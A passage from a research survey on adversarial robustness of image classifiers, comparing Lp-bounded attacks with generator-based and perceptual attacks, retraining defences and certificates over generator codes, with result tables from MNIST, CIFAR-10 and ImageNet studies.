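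This happens because a point is unusual when it lies far from the centre relative to the spread. A shift of 0.1 is a full standard deviation in the narrow direction but only about a thirtieth of one in the wide direction. An attacker limited to a fixed shift size therefore pushes points off the manifold, and the learner adapts to those pushes.

The proof covers a learner that fits a Gaussian distribution, not a neural network, and Xiao and colleagues swapped the order of the maximisation and the averaging to obtain the formula. They also looked for the same pattern in real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Images attacked against an adversarially trained network varied more than the originals in the directions where the data varies least, but not in those where it varies most.

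Xiao and colleagues then attacked real classifiers by running PGD on the latent code of a class-conditional generator. The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
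| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the code attack on all three datasets, but by only 5 to 7 points, compared with 39 to 92 points under the pixel attack. This supports the view that Lp training mostly misses changes made through a generator, but not the stronger claim that the training does harm.

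The size of the remaining failure is less certain. On MNIST, the attack could move every code value by up to 1, ten times the tolerance that Song and colleagues allowed before their penalty began. Xiao and colleagues chose the step sizes by the quality of the generated images, relied on the conditional generator to preserve the class, and report no human labels in the main text. The hardened ImageNet network's accuracy on unattacked images was 73.31%, far above the 55% to 58% of the hardened ResNet-50s that Dunn and colleagues used, so the network probably faced an easier version of the task.

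Changing a generative model's latent code can alter an image a great deal, so Xiao and colleagues also tried L2-bounded pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, restricted to the directions in which images of a class vary most or least. On an ordinary network, attacks along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced accuracy to 12%, and attacks along the 500 of least variation reduced it to 22%. The first, on-manifold attack was therefore stronger, even though Stutz and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks leave the manifold.

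The text gives the hardened network's accuracy as 58.74% and 66.43% under the two confined attacks with 1,000 directions, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which attack. It gives 73.22% under ordinary PGD. Ordinary PGD can make every change the confined attacks can, so at the same radius it should not leave higher accuracy. Unless the radii differed, at least one of the figures is wrong or the ordinary PGD was too weak. The claim about hardened networks therefore rests mainly on the code attacks.

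### Which attackers matter

These experiments show that Lp training gives little protection against some changes. Whether Lp robustness therefore covers the wrong changes depends on the threats the defender faces. Song and colleagues consider any image that fools a classifier without confusing people a potential threat. By that standard, a defence limited to small pixel changes leaves out most potential threats.

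In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a system where those rules apply. The example can involve a hypothetical future threat, but they prefer one based on a real situation, and they consider a rough outline the bare minimum.

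Neither kind of attack passes this test automatically. An attacker who can replace a stop sign with one in an unusual font can also remove or cover the sign, which is easier and doesn't require a classifier's gradients. Cheque forgery is a better example for generated digits. A forger who wants a bank's software to misread the amount writes the whole cheque, so the digits don't have to match an existing image and only have to look normal to a clerk.

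An attacker is limited to small pixel changes only when they have to reuse a particular picture and hide the alteration from someone who may compare it with the original. Such cases exist, but someone uploading a picture of a banned product to a shopping site can crop it, recolour it or generate a new one, and the site's filter has to handle all of these.

Dunn and colleagues describe their method as a test of safety under plausible shifts in the input, not as a security evaluation, so it doesn't need to assume an attacker. But the changes it tests have to be ones that the classifier will meet in use, and searching for the worst change to each image doesn't show how often such changes occur.

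#### A contest without a radius

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed settling the question with a contest. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, as long as people agreed on what it showed, and would win if the classifier was confidently wrong. Using two very different classes avoids most disputes over labels.

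The contest replaces the Lp ball with a human judgement that both sides accept in advance. It doesn't answer the question Gilmer and colleagues ask, because it doesn't specify a particular attacker. Brown and colleagues were announcing the contest, not reporting its outcome. They presented it as ongoing, with a warm-up stage, and asked readers to comment on the detailed rules. The 2021 event in Chen, Mao and colleagues' *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* was a separate contest about attacks on ImageNet, whereas Brown and colleagues wanted to evaluate defences.

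#### The case for a checkable minimum

Defenders of Lp norms can accept that attackers aren't limited to an Lp radius and still argue that robustness within it is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer when every pixel shifts by an invisible amount is clearly broken. Researchers can also check this requirement, because they can measure Lp distances exactly, compare thousands of classifiers under the same attack, and prove the result with a certificate. Measuring unrestricted robustness requires people to label every image, and they can't label all the images an attacker might make.

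The argument for Lp robustness assumes that the Lp ball around an image contains only images of the same class. If it contains images of other classes, a classifier can pass the robustness check by misclassifying them.

### When the ball is too large

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when that condition fails. Besides the usual adversarial example, where the classifier's answer changes and the true class doesn't, they define the reverse. An invariance adversarial example x* of a correctly classified image x satisfies

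$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \ne o(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$$

where x* must still show some recognisable class. In their illustration, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and a classifier that has learned to ignore changes of that size still calls it a 3.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. A classifier that is robust at a radius above ε*(x) must misclassify that changed image. A classifier that is robust only at a smaller radius can be right on every image within that radius, but larger changes that keep the class may still fool it. For photographs, no Lp radius avoids both problems. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size leaves the bird in place.

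Replacing Lp with another distance, even a perceptual one such as LPIPS, would not completely remove the difficulty. Suppose a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify every image correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and giving each new image the class of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

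To test real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits for each norm so that people would see a different digit. Their program looks for the training image of another class that is closest to the original after small rotations and shifts, and uses it to guide the change. They also made some images by hand. They counted an attack as successful if about 70% or more of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

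| Attack | Images whose digit changed for people |
|---|---|
| No change | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At 0.4, a white pixel can fall to 0.6 and a black one can rise to 0.4, so the contrast between the stroke and the background can shrink from 1 to 0.2. Tramèr and colleagues tried these images on a certified classifier from 2019 that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatic images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The 12% is to be expected from the certificate, because people saw a new digit in 88% of the handmade images, while the classifier provably keeps the old one in most cases.

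About a quarter of digits can change class within a radius of 0.3, which Madry and colleagues trained for, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at that radius would mislabel the changed digits. Tramèr and colleagues also report that more robust classifiers disagreed with people more often on the paper's images. Even classifiers made robust at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended classifiers.

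They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task with classifiers robust to large changes, and they expected the same trade-off on harder tasks once training improved. The small labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the trade-off has begun to appear on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even under an attack that isn't designed to change the class.

Enlarging the Lp ball is not a useful way to cover generated images. The ball would need an L-infinity radius of about 0.84 to include the generated digits that Dunn and colleagues measured, and a classifier that gave the same answer throughout that ball could not tell a 3 from an 8.

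### What each side would have to show

People who think that Lp robustness covers the wrong changes need to separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of the accuracy loss it causes. One way is to train an ordinary ResNet-50 on part of ImageNet, so that its accuracy is only about 58%, then repeat the early-layer test of Dunn and colleagues on it and on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 of equal accuracy. If smaller changes of shape still fool the adversarially trained network, adversarial training itself is doing harm. If changes of the same size fool both, the adversarially trained network's errors are those of an inaccurate classifier.

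The comparison should use the same starting images for both networks, and people should confirm the labels without seeing the original. It should also include several generators, since a weakness that appears only with BigGAN's pictures may come from BigGAN. A security claim would require naming an attacker, like the cheque forger, and showing that generating images works better for that attacker than simpler methods, such as writing many odd digits and keeping the ones the software misreads.

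People who defend Lp robustness as a minimum requirement have to show that their radius is too small for changes within it to alter an image's true class. That means asking people to try to change the class of images within the ball, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and reporting how often they succeed. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255, a success rate near zero would support treating Lp robustness as a minimum, while a rate like the 26% for digits at 0.3 would mean that the leaderboard rewards some wrong answers.

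Those who treat Lp robustness as a minimum requirement also need to show that it justifies the loss in accuracy. If it does, among classifiers with the same accuracy on unmodified images, those with higher robust accuracy should make fewer errors on generated images with confirmed labels. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest a small benefit, 7 points on ImageNet with almost equal accuracy on unmodified images, but can't establish it without human labels. A defender whose attackers are limited to small pixel changes doesn't need this evidence, but does need to identify those attackers.

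## Retraining and certifying against generated images

A defender whose classifier fails on generated images can add those images to its training set, much as adversarial training adds perturbed photographs. The retrained classifier will usually classify those images correctly, but it may still fail on images from an attacker who adapts to it. If some of the added images did not show their intended class, the classifier will also have learned wrong labels.

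### Rounds of retraining on MNIST

In 2019, Dunn and colleagues retrained a digit classifier, which used Madry and colleagues' architecture, on images from their fine-tuned GAN. In each round, the attacker started again from the original GAN and fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier. The defender then added 80,000 of the new generator's images to the training set and continued training until the classifier reached almost 100% accuracy.

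Fine-tuning the generator raised the share of its images that fooled the classifier to more than 80% in the first few rounds, and did so again after 30 rounds, when the training set held about 2.4 million generated images. Dunn and colleagues think that the classifier may have learned to resist the earlier kinds of image, but that each new fine-tuning produces a kind it has not trained on. They think a generator with no distance limit is unlikely to run out of new kinds.

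They also retrained the classifier against the GAN code search of Song and colleagues, and this quickly stopped the attack. Retraining took only 300 steps on batches of 64 images, about 19,000 in total, which the code search produced during training. Because the generator is fixed, the code search can return only images that the GAN can already generate. Once the classifier gets most of those right, the search finds few that fool it.

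The two tests also differ in how the classifier was trained. In the code-search test, it trained on new attack images at every step. In the test with the fine-tuned GAN, it trained on a stored collection and then stayed fixed while the attacker had 5,000 steps to adapt to it. A defender could instead keep updating the classifier while the attacker fine-tunes the generator, and Dunn and colleagues accept that future work may find a defence.

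#### Did the later images keep their labels?

Nobody reports having checked the labels of the retraining images. Workers confirmed 80% of the labels for Dunn and colleagues, but those images came from a separate attack on Wong and Kolter's certified network. About one training step in ten pushed the generator towards misclassified images in that attack, compared with four in ten in the retraining rounds. The higher proportion raises the success rate but makes the digits less realistic. The retraining rounds were much shorter, though, at 5,000 steps instead of 45,000, which may have limited the loss of realism.

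Wrong labels would affect the classifier as well as the success rate. If 20% of the images had changed class, each round would add 16,000 wrongly labelled digits to the training set. If the attacker asked for a 3 and the generator produced an 8, the defender would train the classifier to label that 8 as a 3. In the next round, the generator could fool the classifier with an ordinary 8. Some of the attack's continued success may therefore come from the defender's training data.

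The later images may also have drifted further from their intended labels than the early ones, because once a classifier gets the well-drawn digits right, the attacker finds mostly badly drawn ones. At a fooling rate of 80%, the classifier would be making real errors on about 64% of the images in a late round if people confirmed 80% of the labels, but on only about 24% if they confirmed 30%. Having people label a few hundred images from each of rounds 1, 10 and 30 would show whether the images drifted.

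### Training on pixel changes and code changes together

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, train against an ordinary pixel attack and an attack on the generator's code at the same time:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),\, y_i\big) \Big\}$$

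Here g is the generator, w_i is the code of the i-th training image, and y_i is its label. The pixel radius ε is 4/255 and the code radius η is 0.02. Each training step runs a five-step PGD search for both parts.

The method needs a code for every training image, so Lin and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs, sorted into ten broad classes, and searched for the code whose output came closest to each photograph. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these reconstructions instead of the photographs, so the generator could produce every training image exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent on reconstructed test images. None of the classifiers was trained on the fog attack, which adds adversarial fog.

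| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Pixel changes only | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 |
| Code changes only | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 |

Training on code changes gave almost no protection against pixel changes, and training on pixel changes gave little against code changes. Training on both kept nearly all of the pixel robustness and almost tripled the accuracy under the code attack, but the classifier still misclassified four in five images under that attack. On the original photographs, the classifier trained on both was more accurate than the pixel-trained one without an attack (74.72% against 71.08%) and under fog (36.25% against 23.28%), but slightly less accurate under PGD on pixels.

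The first two rows exactly match the ImageNet figures of Xiao and colleagues, so those figures evidently describe this ten-class task. The 7-point benefit that Lp training seemed to bring on ImageNet was therefore measured on ten broad classes and one generator.

Lin and colleagues attacked their classifier with the same StyleGAN they had used to train it. Retraining also worked against a fixed generator for Dunn and colleagues, but it failed when the attacker could change the generator's weights, which Lin and colleagues did not try. Lin and colleagues also used one generator for all ten classes, which had led to wrong labels for Stutz and colleagues. But accuracy on new images rose by more than 3 points in their experiment, whereas it fell slightly in the one by Stutz and colleagues, so probably few images changed class at a radius of 0.02.

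#### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Pixel training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) give conditions under which this drop disappears. They study two-class classifiers and model an image as x = φ(Wz), where z is a short code, the matrix W maps it to a long list of pixel values, and φ acts on each value separately.

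Suppose φ leaves the values unchanged and W stretches every direction of the code by at least a factor σ. A pixel change of L2 size ε can then shift the code by at most ε/σ. If σ is 10 and ε is 1, the attacker can shift the code by at most 0.1, which is too little to move most images into the other class. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if σ grows fast enough with the number of pixels, the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy also becomes the most robust one.

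This is a reason for optimism about pixel robustness, since real images seem to have short codes. CIFAR-10 images, for example, have 3,072 values but an estimated 35 or so underlying dimensions. The same reasoning doesn't help against an attacker who uses a generator, because they can change z directly and move it as far as they like, however much W stretches it.

### Training against perceptual distance

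A defender can also keep the idea of a ball around each photograph but measure its radius with a distance closer to human perception. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use the LPIPS distance:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's activations for image x, rescaled so that each layer counts similarly. Their perceptual adversarial training replaces the Lp ball in ordinary adversarial training with all images within a set LPIPS distance of the photograph. To search this region, they developed the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty for any distance beyond the limit.

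In a test of the LPIPS distance, people on Mechanical Turk saw pairs of ImageNet pictures, one after the other, and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Lp distances vary widely between attacks that people notice equally often, so an Lp ball would need a huge radius to include them all, while a moderate LPIPS radius is enough.

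The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. Warping shifts parts of the image slightly. The "all four" column is the percentage of images the classifier gets right under all four attacks in the columns before it.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 radius 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
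| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The perceptually trained classifier did far better on attacks it had not trained on, but lost about 13 to 15 points of ordinary accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best perceptual classifier was right on 32.5% of images under all five attacks tested, compared with 12.3% after L2 training. LPA still reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, so perceptual training leaves a classifier weak against a stronger perceptual attack than the one it trained on.

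*R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version hardened against attack and used the new distance to limit the search for adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the perceptually trained classifier held up fairly well against attacks limited by the original distance but was highly vulnerable to those limited by the hardened one. Part of the difference may come from larger changes to the images, because equal limits on the two distances need not allow equal changes. Still, any distance computed by a neural network has errors that a search can exploit.

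Laidlaw and colleagues train against changes too small for people to notice, not against unrestricted adversarial examples, and they don't claim to cover images made from scratch. A newly generated face has no original image, so there is no LPIPS ball for it to lie in. An AdvDiffuser image made from a photograph may well lie in the LPIPS ball around that photograph, since the LPIPS distance between them is small. Running AdvDiffuser against a perceptually trained classifier would therefore be a useful test.

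### Training on AdvDiffuser's images

Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's images, then tested them with pixel and perceptual attacks. They trained one classifier on attacked versions of photographs, one on images made from scratch and one on both. They compared these with a classifier by Engstrom and colleagues that had L2 adversarial training. All figures are accuracy in percent. The JPEG attack changes the frequency components that JPEG compression stores.

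| Training | No attack | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 radius 1 | Warping | Recolouring | JPEG | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser, from photographs | 81.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 35.6 |
| AdvDiffuser, from scratch | 61.2 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 6.8 | 34.4 | 17.6 | 30.2 |
| AdvDiffuser, both | 67.0 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 2.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 30.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 0.4 | 38.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

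Chen and colleagues present this as robustness to threats the classifiers did not train on. The only large gain is against LPA, where accuracy rises from zero to between 30% and 36%. The other gains are small or inconsistent, and both Lp attacks do more damage to these classifiers than to the L2-trained one. Accuracy on unmodified images falls by 8 to 29 points.

The LPA figures are doubtful. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, LPA was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on eleven of the twelve classifiers, and came within half a percentage point of the strongest on the twelfth. Here it is one of the weakest. The classifier trained on altered photographs keeps 35.6% accuracy under LPA but only 1.5% under warping. Its accuracy under LPA is also more than three times that of the best classifier trained against perceptual attacks.

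This may be because the search went badly on the retrained classifiers, whose gradients could have become misleading. That is more likely than a smaller LPA radius, since the L2-trained classifier's 0.0% suggests that the radius was not small. An attack that doesn't use gradients would show whether the robustness is real. The three retrained classifiers' accuracies under all the attacks together are also at most 1.5%, 6.8% and 2.4%, their lowest figures in the table.

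The table has no column for attacks by AdvDiffuser, so it doesn't show whether training on AdvDiffuser's images stops AdvDiffuser.

### Testing a retrained classifier

The defender should rerun the whole attack on the retrained weights, with at least the original computing budget, and let the attacker fine-tune the generator. The most common mistake would be to test the new classifier on the images that fooled the old one instead. After the attack, people should label a sample of both the new attack images and the images used in training.

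To measure how far the improvement extends, the defender can test the retrained classifier on images from a second generator that was not used in training. If confirmed attack success falls from 60% to 10% with the original GAN but stays at 55% with a diffusion model, retraining has protected the classifier against the GAN's images but little else.

Any gain may also come from the extra data rather than the attack. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench also trained on synthetic images, so a fair comparison needs a control classifier trained on the same number of unattacked images from the same generator. Since AdvDiffuser's images lowered accuracy on unmodified images by up to 29 points, the defender should report that accuracy, along with accuracy under AutoAttack, before and after retraining.

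### Certificates over a generator's output

Retraining gives no guarantee against the next attack. An ordinary certificate does, but only for a ball of pixel changes around an image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, move the ball into a generator's code space. Their generator takes an image x and a code z and returns an altered version of x. The set of allowed changes is

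$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns the alterations from pairs of pictures, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. It learns to compress the difference between the two pictures into a code and to rebuild the altered picture from the original and the code. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used twelve blur, weather and digital corruptions. Half of the real corruptions had codes within a radius of 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2.

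They first used the set for adversarial training, with PGD searching over codes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | No attack | Ordinary corruptions | Code attack, radius 3.9 | Code attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
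| Worst images from the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on random images from the generator accounts for most of the improvement, and searching for the worst ones adds 12 points at the larger radius. This classifier lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images, unlike those trained on AdvDiffuser's images. But the test favours it because the same generator produced both the training images and the attacks.

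#### From codes to a proof

The certificate uses randomized smoothing on the codes instead of the pixels. The defender draws 10,000 random codes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, generates an altered image from each and lets the classifier vote. If p is a cautious lower estimate of the winning class's share, no code within the radius

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 3.19 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 4.1. Because the estimate comes from random samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

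At σ = 3.19, the classifier was right with a certificate of at least 3.9 on 39.4% of test images. That radius includes most defocus blur and JPEG compression. Fog, snow and frost lie beyond a radius of 5, and no image received a certificate of 10.2. (The table of results also lists 86.7% at radius 2.7, exactly the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images, which looks like a copying error.)

Wong and Kolter did the same for lighting, using a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The certified model was correct on 12.4% of pixels for any lighting code within the median radius, compared with 30.7% under ordinary lighting changes.

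#### What the generator leaves out and lets in

The proof covers only the generator's images, which approximate the real ones. On CIFAR-10, the closest image in the generator's set differed from the real corrupted photograph by a mean squared error of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is typically a difference of about 18/255 per value, more than twice the usual L-infinity radius. A classifier can therefore have a valid certificate for the generator's version of a foggy photograph and still misclassify the real one.

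The set can also be too large. Wong and Kolter require it to contain close approximations of the real altered images and to give them a high probability. A generator that could produce every possible image would meet the first requirement, and neither requirement excludes images of another class. In the lighting experiment, the worst images at the full radius had dark shadows that began to hide the objects. If an object disappears or changes class inside the set, a certificate for the old label proves that the classifier is wrong there, as with the oversized Lp balls that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

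The same method could protect against attacks that search an ordinary GAN's codes. On MNIST, Song and colleagues let each value in the code change by up to 0.1 without penalty. For a code of 128 values, that allows an L2 distance of at most about 1.13. A certificate with a larger radius would therefore rule out a successful attack within that tolerance, provided the starting image was classified correctly and the digit stayed the same. It would not protect against an attacker who fine-tunes the generator, as Dunn and colleagues do, because new weights turn the same codes into different pictures.
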